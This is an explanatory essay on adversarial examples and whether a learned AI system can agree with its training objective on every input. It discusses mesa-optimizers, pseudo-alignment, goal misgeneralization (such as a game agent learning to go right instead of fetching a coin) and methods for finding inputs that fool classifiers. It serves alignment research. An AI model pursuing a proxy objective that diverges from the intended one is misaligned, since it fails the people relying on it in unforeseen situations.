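# Adversarial inputs and whether a learned system can be aligned on every possible input

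## What it means to agree with a training objective on every input

An adversarial input is one that someone found by searching for inputs that make a machine-learning system fail. Such a search can succeed even when the system handled everything its developers tried in training and testing. The best-known cases come from image recognition, where a change too slight for a person to notice can lead a program to label almost any photograph an ostrich. These inputs raise two more general questions for AI alignment, the field that works on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The first is whether training, which checks a system on a finite list of examples, can ever produce a system whose goal matches the training goal on everything outside that list. The second is whether anyone needs it to.

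Developers train a learned system rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They choose an objective, a formula that scores how well the system does, and run a learning algorithm that adjusts the system's internal numbers (its parameters) until the system scores well on the training data. For an image classifier, the objective penalises wrong labels. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and reward, the objective is usually the agent's expected total reward.

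### Base objective and mesa-objective

Much of the vocabulary for comparing goals comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. A learning algorithm is an optimizer because it searches through possible parameter settings. The criterion it uses to select among systems is the base objective.

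Training sometimes produces a system that itself runs a search, for example by comparing possible plans before acting. Hubinger and colleagues call such a system a mesa-optimizer and the objective it uses in its search the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is whatever criterion training happened to produce that gave good results, and no programmer specifies it.

Many learned systems have no mesa-objective. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it was the cap's designer who searched for a way to do that. Hubinger and colleagues put ordinary image classifiers in the same category, since they generally don't optimize anything themselves, even though training optimizes them for low error.

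If a system has a mesa-objective, training affects it only indirectly. The learning algorithm picks the parameters θ whose policy π, the rule by which the system acts, scores best on the base objective. The mesa-optimizer picks the policy that scores best on the mesa-objective. The learning algorithm never compares the two objectives, and only scores the system's behaviour on the training data against the base objective.

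An agent might be trained in mazes where every door is red. The base objective gives 1 if the agent reaches a door and 0 otherwise. Another objective gives 1 if the agent reaches something red and 0 otherwise. The two are equivalent on the training mazes, so an agent that pursues either one gets a perfect score. They differ in a maze where the doors are blue and some red objects are not doors. An agent that goes to a blue door there has generalised as its developers hoped, while one that goes to a red object is navigating just as competently towards the wrong thing.

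Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer robustly aligned if its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective across distributions, where a distribution specifies which inputs appear and how often. They call it pseudo-aligned if the agreement holds on past training data but not robustly across possible future data. One kind of pseudo-alignment, called approximate alignment, arises when the system cannot represent the base objective exactly.

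All of this concerns inner alignment, the match between the mesa-objective and the base objective. Outer alignment is the separate problem of whether the base objective captures what the developers wanted, since a system could agree perfectly with a badly chosen objective.

### Adversarial examples and other failing inputs

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image, picked a wrong label, and used an optimization routine to search for the smallest change to the pixels that would make a network output that label. This worked for every sample on every network they studied, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals.

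The standard definition follows that recipe. Take an input x whose correct class is c. An adversarial example is an input x + d for which two things hold:

- the class that the network rates most probable for x + d is not c;
- ‖d‖ ≤ e, where ‖d‖ is a norm (a measure of the size of the change d) and e is a small limit set in advance.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) uses the most common setting for small colour images, in which no colour value may change by more than 8/255 of its range.

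This definition assumes that such a small change doesn't alter the correct label. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) makes this an explicit condition by requiring that x and x + d belong to the same class according to a ground-truth classifier, which represents how a person would label them. That classifier also has an extra label for inputs that belong to no class. Such inputs matter for agreement on "every input" because, if nobody can say whether a patch of static is a bird or a bicycle, the base objective defines no correct label for a system to agree with. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) faced the same difficulty in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* when they designed a contest in which attackers could submit any picture. They chose the task of telling birds from bicycles partly because people can decide the correct label of an arbitrary image, with "ambiguous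 / not obvious" as one of the permitted answers.

Random testing is a poor way to find adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues altered images of handwritten digits to fool a small network with two hidden layers. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, an average distortion of 0.058 was enough to make the network misclassify every image, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors. They describe the failures as low-probability "pockets" that optimization finds efficiently but sampling around an image seldom hits.

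The failures can also occur far from ordinary inputs. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used an evolutionary algorithm that repeatedly mutated images and kept the ones a network assigned to some class with the most confidence. People could not recognise the resulting images as anything, but networks labelled them as familiar objects with over 99% confidence. More recently, Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it until a classifier's confidence in a class such as "cat" passed 90%. Their examples still look like noise.

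*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses a broader definition that also covers these cases, under which an adversarial example is any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. The input need not be close to a natural image, but an attacker must still have searched for it. A failing input, by contrast, is any input on which a system violates the standard under discussion, whether or not anyone has found it, so a system can have failing inputs for years before it has a known adversarial example.

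### How many inputs there are

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, three for each pixel. If each number can take 256 values, there are 256³⁰⁷² possible images, or about 10⁷³⁹⁸. A training set of a trillion different images of this size would contain about one in every 10⁷³⁸⁶ of them. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different prompts of 1,000 tokens.

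Even a single photograph has up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ variants within the limit of 8/255. Each of its 3,072 colour values can rise or fall by up to eight steps or stay the same. That gives 17 settings per value (fewer near pure black or full brightness), and so up to 17³⁰⁷² combinations.

A system has too many possible inputs for anyone to check them one at a time, but that doesn't make agreement on every input impossible. A very small program can correctly decide whether any whole number is even by looking at its last digit, although there are infinitely many whole numbers. Whether a trained network can do the same for an objective as imprecise as "this picture contains a bird" depends on the objective and on how the network learns.

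### Three things "agree" can mean

Suppose an agent can bring about one of three outcomes, A, B or C, and the base objective scores them 10, 6 and 1. Here are four candidate mesa-objectives.

| Objective | A | B | C | Agreement with the base objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base objective | 10 | 6 | 1 | |
| Candidate 1 | 10 | 6 | 1 | equal scores, same ranking, same choice |
| Candidate 2 | 100 | 40 | 0 | same ranking, same choice |
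| Candidate 3 | 10 | 1 | 6 | same choice only |
| Candidate 4 | 6 | 10 | 1 | none |

Equal scores guarantee the same ranking, and the same ranking guarantees the same choice among sure outcomes. The reverse is not true in either case. Candidate 2 ranks every outcome correctly but gives different scores, and Candidate 3 correctly picks A but ranks B and C in the wrong order.

The weaker kinds of agreement are also more fragile. If outcome A is unavailable, the best remaining outcome is B under the base objective but C under Candidate 3. A system with Candidate 3 as its objective, which had looked perfect, now scores 1 when it could have scored 6. Candidate 2 still agrees with the base objective after that change, but not once chance is introduced. If the choice is between B for certain and a coin toss between A and C, the toss is worth 5.5 on average under the base objective, less than the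 6 for B. Under Candidate 2, the toss is worth 50 and B is worth 40, so a system with that objective chooses the toss.

Theorists of reward learning avoid the trouble with chance by ranking policies, each of which already includes a mixture of possible results. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that, in a fixed environment, two reward functions rank all policies in the same order if and only if some combination of three kinds of change turns one into the other. The first multiplies every reward by a positive constant. The second, potential shaping, adds a bonus for the state the agent enters and subtracts a matching one for the state it leaves. The third shifts reward among the possible results of an action without changing the expected reward. Having the same best policies is a looser requirement. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement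 Learning* (2024) describes the changes that preserve those policies, which can alter the reward function considerably as long as the same actions stay optimal in each state.

Hubinger and colleagues do not limit "agree" to one of these meanings. They describe approximate alignment as the two objectives being approximately the same function, which concerns scores. Elsewhere they mention earlier work that took a monotonic relation between a learned reward and the true one (when one goes up, so does the other) as the sign of alignment, which concerns ranking. In the maze example, agreement depends on where the agent goes.

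How much an imperfect copy of the base objective matters depends on which sense of agreement is meant. If the mesa-objective's score for each outcome is off by at most δ, and the best outcome beats the runner-up by more than 2δ, the system still chooses the best one. In the table that gap is 4, so errors smaller than 2 are harmless. When the outcomes are closer together, the system's choice can fall short of the best by at most 2δ. Inexact scores can therefore still lead to good choices, provided the error is small on *every* outcome under consideration. Adversarial examples cast doubt on that condition. A classifier outputs the label it rates highest, and an adversarial example makes it output the wrong one, often with high confidence, so agreement fails even in the weakest of the three senses.

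### Three strengths of demand

Whichever meaning of agreement we choose, we must also specify where it has to hold. The strongest requirement is agreement on every possible input. A weaker one is agreement on every input in a specified set. A third, usually weaker still, is that the probability of disagreement on an input drawn from a specified distribution must be below some small number.

The set can be narrow or wide, and Gilmer and colleagues order the possibilities by what an attacker might be free to submit. The narrowest set allows only changes to a natural image that no person could detect. The next allows visible changes that preserve the content, such as a cropped video of the same boxing match. Wider sets allow any input that looks unsuspicious, or any input that contains a cat. The widest has no restrictions, so "every input in a stated set" then means every possible input.

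A network can do well when judged by its probability of being right and fail completely when it must be right on every input in a set. Salvatore and colleagues examined a standard image classifier that labelled 94.78% of ordinary test images correctly. Its robust accuracy, the share of test images for which it gives the right label on the whole neighbourhood within the 8/255 limit, was 0%, so every test image had a misclassified input within that limit. Robust accuracy combines both kinds of demand, because a neighbourhood passes only if the classifier is right on every input in it, and the score is the share of neighbourhoods that pass. Salvatore and colleagues note that any measured value above zero is an upper bound, because a stronger attack might succeed where the known ones failed.

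The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* gives a reason for the strongest demand, agreement on every input, and the reason has little to do with hackers. Suppose a learned function judges whether an action looks good, and is almost always right on natural inputs. If another process then searches an enormous space of actions for the ones that score highest, it will reach highly unnatural inputs, where the function may behave very differently. Someone inclined to demand less might drop agreement altogether and ask only for acceptable behaviour, meaning behaviour that avoids catastrophe.

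The definition of robust alignment requires agreement "across distributions" but doesn't specify which ones. The requirement is strongest if it covers all distributions. A distribution can put all its probability on a single input, so an objective that agrees with the training objective under every distribution must agree with it on every input.

In the maze example, the agent that turned out well walks to the blue door. If its vision depends on a neural network like the ones that Szegedy and colleagues tested, there is probably some pattern of paint on a wall that the network classifies as a door, and the agent will walk up to the wall. It is disputed whether this reveals a wrong objective or only poor vision, and evidence from image classifiers can't settle this directly, because most of them have no mesa-objective. If the painted wall counts as disagreement, this agent is pseudo-aligned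 under that reading, and so is the agent that chases red objects, even though the terms exist to tell the two apart. If robust alignment means agreement on every input, do adversarial examples make every learned system pseudo-aligned, and the distinction empty?

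## Why limited capacity and limited data are said to rule out perfect agreement

Two ordinary limits could support the claim that no learned system agrees with its base objective on every input, even if no one had found an adversarial example. A network has a fixed amount of storage, and the base objective may not fit in it. Training also covers only a small share of the possible inputs, and many different objectives give identical results on that share. Hubinger and colleagues discuss both limits and conclude that robust alignment is hard to achieve, but showing that it is impossible would take more argument.

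### An objective that does not fit

A mesa-optimizer has to represent its objective in its parameters. If the base objective doesn't fit there, training can achieve approximate alignment at best. Hubinger and colleagues add that even if the network could barely represent the objective, it may still learn only an approximation, because representing the objective exactly is difficult. A larger network eases the problem, though they suspect that it also makes a mesa-optimizer more likely to appear.

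Counting shows how easily an objective can be too large. The simplest kind of objective is a rule that answers yes or no to every input. There are 2ⁿ inputs of n bits, and each can get either answer, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible rules, as Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) note in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* Picking out one rule takes 2ⁿ bits, one for each answer. For n = 40, that is about 1.1 × 10¹² bits.

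A network with 10 billion parameters of 16 bits each can be fully described in 1.6 × 10¹¹ bits, the product of the two numbers. *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (2024) sets out this way of calculating the size. Each setting of the parameters computes one rule, so the network can compute at most 2^(1.6 × 10¹¹) rules, which is at most one in every 2^(9.4 × 10¹¹) of the possible yes-or-no rules on 40-bit inputs. Forty bits is only about five characters of text, while a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels takes 24,576 bits.

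Parameter count alone can be a misleading measure of capacity, because it leaves out how many bits each parameter holds. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof that roughly √N parameters are enough to memorise N labelled points. But N arbitrary yes/no labels still take N bits to store, so each of those parameters would need about √N bits.

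In practice, networks seem to store far less than 16 bits per parameter. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained GPT-style models on random data, which contain no pattern to learn, so the models could get answers right only by memorising them. Memorisation levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a similar experiment with random labels and small transformers (the usual design for language models), and finds only about 0.78 bits. For factual knowledge, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) takes a range of 2 to 4 bits from earlier work. These figures depend on how the researchers trained the models, so only the 16-bit figure is a hard ceiling. The choice of figure matters little, because each extra bit of input doubles the number of answers to store.

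| Basis for the estimate | Bits per parameter | Capacity of 10 billion parameters | Longest input for which every rule could fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw storage | 16 | 1.6 × 10¹¹ bits | 37 bits |
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 3.6 × 10¹⁰ bits | 35 bits |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.78 | 7.8 × 10⁹ bits | 32 bits |

For the same reason, making the network ten times larger buys only about three more bits of input.

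One proposal is that limited capacity makes a network vulnerable to adversarial inputs through superposition, which means representing more features than the network's internal space has dimensions. Features are properties of the input that the network keeps track of, and each is represented as a direction in that space. When there are more features than dimensions, the directions can't all be at right angles, so features interfere with each other. An attacker can then make small changes to many overlapping features that add up to a large change in one. In the toy networks of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), vulnerability to attack rose with the number of features per dimension, apart from a dip where features paired up in opposite directions. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports that in a different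 toy setting, which had no superposition, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed at every size of change tested. The only way to change the network's answer was to turn the input into a real member of the other class. These results are decent evidence that superposition can produce adversarial inputs, though the networks were far simpler than the ones people use.

Li and colleagues study how large a network must be to label the whole neighbourhood of each point correctly. For N training points in d dimensions, a size of roughly N × d is enough. Doing well on the neighbourhoods of new points can require a size that grows exponentially with d, even when the two classes are well separated and a flat boundary divides them. The flat boundary labels the points themselves correctly, but it can run too close to some of them. If the data lie on a surface with only k dimensions, the size need only grow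 exponentially with k. Like the count of rules, this is a worst-case result. For some pairs of classes, no network of moderate size can label the neighbourhoods of new points well, but the result does not establish whether birds and bicycles are such a pair.

### Data that many objectives fit

Even if a model has enough storage, the data may not contain enough information to single out the intended objective, a difficulty called unidentifiability. Hubinger and colleagues say this closely resembles the reason models are susceptible to adversarial examples, which is that many ways of classifying the data other than the one the programmers had in mind also do well in training.

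Suppose each input consists of 20 yes/no features, so that there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible inputs, and the developers label 10,000 different ones. Each of the remaining 1,038,576 inputs could have either of two labels, so 2^1,038,576 complete labellings fit the training data perfectly. Exactly one of them agrees with the base objective on every input. Limited capacity rules out few of these labellings, since any one of them takes only 131 kilobytes to store.

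A learner with no preference among the rules that fit its training data could not predict the labels of unseen inputs. Mingard and colleagues tried this with 7-bit inputs, labelling 64 of the 128 and leaving 2⁶⁴ rules that fit. A learner that picked among these at random did no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. This is an instance of a "no free lunch" theorem. As Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) explain in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen inputs across all possible yes/no problems.

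Mesa-optimizers add another source of ambiguity because training selects them only by their outputs. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a training environment in which pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. The base objective rewards light. An agent that values button presses and an agent that values light would both press the button whenever they can. The reward arrives with the light rather than the press, so the data distinguish the two objectives, but the learning algorithm scores the agents' behaviour, which is identical. More training in the same environment won't separate them, but adding even one room with a broken button might.

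In adversarial training, developers search for inputs on which the system fails and train on them. This can make the base objective the easiest one for training to reach only if every easier objective disagrees with it in some situation that training includes. If "easier" means "shorter to write down in bits", the number of these rivals grows exponentially with the length of the base objective. An objective of 30 bits has up to about a billion shorter ones. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect the method to be very difficult for complicated objectives, "though not impossible". One well-chosen situation can eliminate many rivals at once, so a billion rivals don't necessarily require a billion situations. The hardest rivals to eliminate are those that disagree with the base objective only in rare situations.

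### What a learner's preferences add

Real learning systems tend to learn some of the rules that fit their data rather than others. Without this tendency, called inductive bias, no network would work on new inputs. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, use the example of a network learning to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 possible functions from pairs to sums. Almost every function that fits the 992 training problems gets nearly all the others wrong, yet trained networks generalise to new problems.

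Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but do badly on new data. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for doing badly on held-out data. The resulting networks scored nearly perfectly on the training set but less than 53% on the test set, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training on the same task reached 98.5%.

A preference for simple functions explains much of this. When Mingard and colleagues set a network's parameters at random, the probability of getting a given function fell roughly exponentially with the function's complexity. Even in a network they had deliberately made less biased, the simplest functions came up about 10²⁵ times as often as the average one. Its weaker bias made it generalise much worse when the target function was simple, and both kinds of network did badly when the target was very complex.

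Inductive bias can make a learner right about most unseen inputs, but being right about all of them is harder. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) shows why with an example in which the true rule is either "always no" or "no, except when every feature is off". With 20 features, the two rules differ on one input out of 1,048,576. A random selection of 10,000 distinct inputs has about a 1% chance of including that input, and without it the training data are the same under both rules. A learner that prefers the simpler rule will then choose "always no". If the exception is real, that learner is 99.9999% accurate but still wrong on one input. A learner with the opposite preference fails when there is no exception. The paper proves that, with d features, every learner needs on the order of 2^d random examples to identify the right rule reliably, whichever it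 is. Bringing the *average* error below 1/d takes only about d² examples, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The exception can look less contrived. In another example, the input encodes two numbers, and the rule is either "the left number is larger" or "the left number is at least as large". The two rules disagree only on ties. With 40-bit inputs, about one in a million random examples is a tie.

Even if most of the objectives that fit the training data are wrong, it doesn't follow that training will probably produce a wrong one, and Belrose and Pope attack this inference. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with Bertrand's paradox. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on whether the chord is chosen by its endpoints, its distance from the centre along a radius,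 or its midpoint. The share of wrong objectives likewise depends on what one counts. Several replies to Belrose and Pope point out that simple functions correspond to many more parameter settings than complex ones do, so someone who counts parameter settings instead of functions will predict that networks generalise.

One of those replies also describes an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right and ignore the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels fixed this. The agent learned to go for the coin, even though an astronomical number of strange objectives would also have fitted the new data. This result is encouraging for anyone who wants a system that usually pursues the right goal, but it is much weaker evidence that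 the system would do so on every possible level.

### Systems that do agree everywhere

The universal claim that no finite learned system can agree with its objective on every input is false. If input length is limited, a digital system has finitely many possible inputs, so a large enough lookup table can store the right answer to each. For 40-bit inputs with one-bit answers, the table takes about 137 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A table for small colour images would be too large to build, but the claim was about all finite systems.

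A very small system can also be correct on every input. A single artificial neuron with 40 weights can compute whether the left number is at least as large as the right for all 1.1 × 10¹² inputs. The weight for each binary digit of the left number is its place value (1, 2, 4 and so on), and the weight for each digit of the right number is minus its place value. The neuron outputs "yes" if the weighted sum is zero or more.

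Reinforcement learning also has easy cases. Suppose an agent moves along a corridor of three rooms and earns a reward of 1 for leaving the third room by its right-hand door, which ends the episode. In each room it can go left or right, and going left in the first room leaves it where it was. A table of six numbers, one for the value of each action in each room, can determine its whole policy. A standard learning algorithm moves each number towards the reward just received plus 0.9 times the value of the best next action. If the agent keeps trying both actions in every room, the values for "right" approach 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and those for "left" approach 0.729, 0.729 and 0.81. An agent that picks the higher value then goes right in all three rooms, which is the best policy under the base objective, and these rooms are the only inputs it can face.

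A small data set is sometimes enough to determine the rule. György and colleagues prove that for any linear rule on d binary features, there is a set of at most 2d + 2 examples (42 for 20 features) from which one standard learner, the maximum-margin classifier, recovers the rule exactly. But whoever picks the examples must already know the rule and must pick them to suit that learner.

A model large enough to represent the correct solution won't necessarily learn it in training, or keep it. György and colleagues cite experiments by Zhang and colleagues on transformers large enough to represent the solution to some simple reasoning problems. The trained models were perfect on new examples from the training distribution but dropped to chance on a different distribution. In another case György and colleagues cite, a transformer began with weights that solved a logic problem exactly, and further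 training on instances of that problem destroyed the exact solution.

The capacity argument depends on the objective's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces it. If that program is longer than the full description of the network plus the code needed to run it, the network can't agree with the objective on every input. If the program is shorter, the capacity argument doesn't rule out perfect agreement, although the network may still lack the computing steps to carry the program out. Most of the 2^(2⁴⁰) possible yes-or-no rules on 40-bit inputs have no program much shorter than their full list of answers, but these rules are essentially random, and nobody trains a system to follow one.

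### Are human intentions short enough?

Goldblum and colleagues give the best evidence for a hopeful answer. They used trained networks to compress the labels of real data sets, including two standard collections of small photographs. Even with the compressed network, the code to run it, and the bits needed to correct its errors included, the total was so much smaller than the original labels that they could reject, with extremely high confidence, the idea that the labels were random. If people's judgements about pictures follow patterns this strongly, perhaps their judgements about good and bad outcomes do too. A person's answers also come from a finite brain, so some finite program must reproduce them.

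That program could be enormous, though, and the compression results don't settle whether exact agreement is possible. They concern collected photographs, a tiny fraction of all possible images, and they allow errors as long as the corrections don't take up too much space. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish between problems that a learner can't learn and adversarial inputs on which a learned model fails.

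György and colleagues distinguish two kinds of task. In deductive reasoning, the rules are clear and every well-formed question has a definite set of correct answers, so they think it reasonable to demand a system that is always right. Where only data define the answer, as in image or speech recognition, they call such perfection "clearly impossible to achieve in general". Most of what people want from an AI system looks more like the second kind of task, since there are no rules for deriving the right answer in a new case.

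Even if the intended goal is compressible, a network may learn a simpler substitute. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selected humans for spreading their genes. An inborn goal of spreading genes would have required an inborn model of DNA, whereas goals such as eating and avoiding pain are much shorter to specify and worked well enough. They expect that in most cases several pseudo-aligned systems will be simpler than any robustly aligned one. The same preference for simplicity that lets networks generalise would then favour the wrong objective.

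Human intentions might also consist of a compact general rule with a long list of exceptions. Listing one exceptional 40-bit input takes 40 bits, so the network with 1.6 × 10¹¹ bits has room for about 4 billion exceptions, or 0.4% of all 40-bit inputs. For small colour images, each exception takes 24,576 bits, so the same network has room for about 6.5 million. But an exception that follows from no pattern has to appear in the training data before any learner can store it.

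## Theorems that make failing inputs unavoidable under stated assumptions

A learner that misses a few exceptions is wrong on only a tiny share of inputs, but those inputs can be close to almost all the others. Several theorems start from a small error rate, or a small tendency to misbehave, and prove that a small change or a short prompt is enough to trigger a failure from almost any starting point. They all rest on assumptions about the data or the system, so a system for which those assumptions are false may avoid these failures.

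### Errors on a high-dimensional sphere

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues proved one of the simplest of these theorems for an artificial task. Each input is a list of n numbers, treated as a point in n-dimensional space. Half the inputs lie on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre, and all points on a sphere are equally likely. The classifier has to decide which sphere a point is on.

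Suppose a classifier mislabels a fraction m of the inner sphere, where m is at most one half. Then, by the theorem, the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest mislabeled point is at most of order z(m)/√n, where z(m) is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability m. This holds for every classifier, whatever its design or training.

The proof relies on the fact that most of a high-dimensional sphere's area lies near its equator, whichever direction is called north. The squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/n and a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√n. With n = 500, that is 0.045, so nearly all points lie within a few times 0.045 of the equator. A single coordinate behaves almost exactly like a normal variable, which exceeds 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time. If the errors form a cap around the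 north pole that covers 1% of the sphere, the cap therefore begins only 2.33 × 0.045 ≈ 0.10 above the equator, and moving a typical point about that far is enough to put it in the cap.

A cap is also the arrangement that keeps the errors farthest from other points on average. This follows from an isoperimetric inequality. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) introduces these inequalities with the oldest example, which concerns areas in the plane. If you surround a shape with a very narrow strip of fixed width, a disc gains less area than any other shape of the same size. On a sphere, the corresponding shape is the cap. Errors scattered over many small patches would have more points close to them, so the average distance to an error would be shorter.

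For n = 500, the formula gives these approximate distances:

| Error rate m | z(m) | Average distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 0.10 |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 0.21 |
| 1 in 10¹⁸ | 8.76 | 0.39 |

Two random points on the unit sphere are about 1.41 apart. At an error rate of 1% in n = 50,000 dimensions, the distance to the nearest error is about 0.01. Adding dimensions shortens this distance, and making errors 10,000 times rarer, from 1% to one in a million, only doubles it.

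Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points in 500 dimensions. It made no errors on 20 million random test points. They then used an attack that moves a point step by step to raise the network's loss (its penalty for wrong answers) while keeping the point on its own sphere, so every failing input it found was a legitimate member of the data set. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits the average distance to about 0.23 for an error rate of one in 10 million. With fewer than 100 dimensions the attack found no errors, although that doesn't prove there were none.

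The theorem does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors, and such a classifier is possible for this task. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network that squares its internal values, which makes the boundary between its two answers an ellipsoid. The ellipsoid's shape depends on 500 numbers, one for each axis, and the network is right on every point of both spheres exactly when all 500 lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on 50 million points, all of them did. After training on only one million, 325 were outside the range, but the estimated error rate was still about 10⁻²⁰, because the 500 numbers together still give the right answer on a typical point. No feasible amount of random testing could distinguish this network from the one trained on 50 million points.

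Training didn't reliably preserve the perfect solution either. When Gilmer and colleagues started the simpler network with a perfect boundary and trained it further, its average loss fell but its worst-case loss rose sharply, and after 1,000 steps they could find adversarial examples again. Other methods may do better on this task. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that a method based on distances between data points gives a near-perfect classifier even with a modest amount of training data, because small changes to a point barely affect the pattern of distances.

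Errors can lie farther from typical inputs in real data than on spheres. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the images and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from a random image. They also trained an ordinary network with a slightly lower error rate, 0.7%, but its errors were only 1.3 away on average. No theorem about all possible classifiers can prove that errors must be closer than the hypothetical set, so this network's errors were about five times closer than they had to be.

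### Classes that fill enough of the space

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended the geometric argument to other distributions of data. They consider a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the space. V is the highest density the class reaches anywhere, relative to an even spread over the whole space, so V = 2 for a class that evenly fills half of it. Take a random member of the class on the unit sphere in n dimensions. With probability at least

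1 − V √(π/8) e^(−(n−1)ε²/2),

the classifier either mislabels it or gives a different label to some point within distance ε of it.

The proof starts with the region that the classifier assigns to other classes, which covers at least half of the sphere, and adds every point within ε of it. By the isoperimetric inequality, the enlarged region covers at least as much of the sphere as a hemisphere enlarged by the same distance, which in high dimensions is almost everything. Only the few remaining points are safe. The formula includes V because the class can have at most V times as many members among those points as it would if it were spread evenly over the sphere. For two classes that each fill half of a 500-dimensional sphere, the formula guarantees that nearly 90% of points are within ε = 0.1 of the region assigned to the other class, and 99.99% are within ε = 0.2.

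Digital images are better modelled as points in a cube, with one dimension for each colour value and every value between 0 and 1. The corresponding probability is at least 1 − U e^(−2πε²)/(2πε), where U is the highest density of the class in the cube. If a class fills half of the cube evenly, a change of length 1 is enough for 99.9% of its members. For comparison, two random points are about 22.6 apart in the 3,072 dimensions of a small colour image. Another version of the theorem limits how many values the attacker may change. Changing 200 of the 3,072 values is enough for all but about nine in a million members of such a class.

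The cube result guarantees nothing under the usual limit of 8/255 on the change in each colour value, because its formula then gives a probability below zero. A better proof would not help much, since Shafahi and colleagues know of sets for which the formula is nearly exact.

The theorem also counts every change of label, whether or not the new label is wrong, so it can apply to a classifier that has no failing inputs. Suppose the correct label depends only on whether the first coordinate is positive, and a classifier applies exactly that rule. Most points on a 500-dimensional sphere are close to the equator, where the label changes, so the theorem still guarantees that nearly 90% of points are within 0.1 of a differently labelled one. Those nearby points are not adversarial examples in the standard sense, because the correct label changes too.

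Real images may also escape the guarantee because they are so concentrated. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, so photographs occupy a tiny part of the cube at very high density. Even mild concentration is enough to make the formula uninformative. Suppose that a class of small colour images fills a smaller cube whose sides are 80% as long. Its volume is 0.8³⁰⁷² ≈ 10⁻²⁹⁸, so U is about 10²⁹⁸. Even for a change of length 10, which is large for images of this size, the formula guarantees nothing once U exceeds about 10²⁷⁵. Real classes are far more concentrated than that, and Salvatore and colleagues estimate that natural images of a single class vary in only about 20 dimensions.

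But high density doesn't prove that a class is safe. If all the classes filled the same smaller cube, we could stretch that cube to full size and apply the theorem again, so safety depends partly on whether the classes are concentrated in separate places. Shafahi and colleagues add that the argument can still apply to images on a thin surface inside the cube, because a little random noise gives the surface some volume.

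Shafahi and colleagues also tested whether images are vulnerable because they have so many dimensions. They enlarged handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of b × b identical pixels, which multiplies the number of dimensions by b². They proved that the size of change needed to guarantee fooling any classifier grows in proportion to b, as does the length of the image vector. Enlarging the digits therefore makes classifiers no easier to fool in principle. In their experiments, classifiers of small colour photographs were much easier to attack than classifiers of enlarged digits with about the same number of dimensions, even after adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the photographs being more spread out. They call the question in their title, "Are adversarial examples inevitable?", "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data,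 the attacker and the measure of distance.

### Images from a smooth generator

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) replaces the condition on density with the assumption that a smooth generator produces each image from a list of d random numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution. In the simplest case, "smooth" means that moving the generator's input by a distance r moves the image by at most L × r for some constant L. Many image-generating networks have roughly this form.

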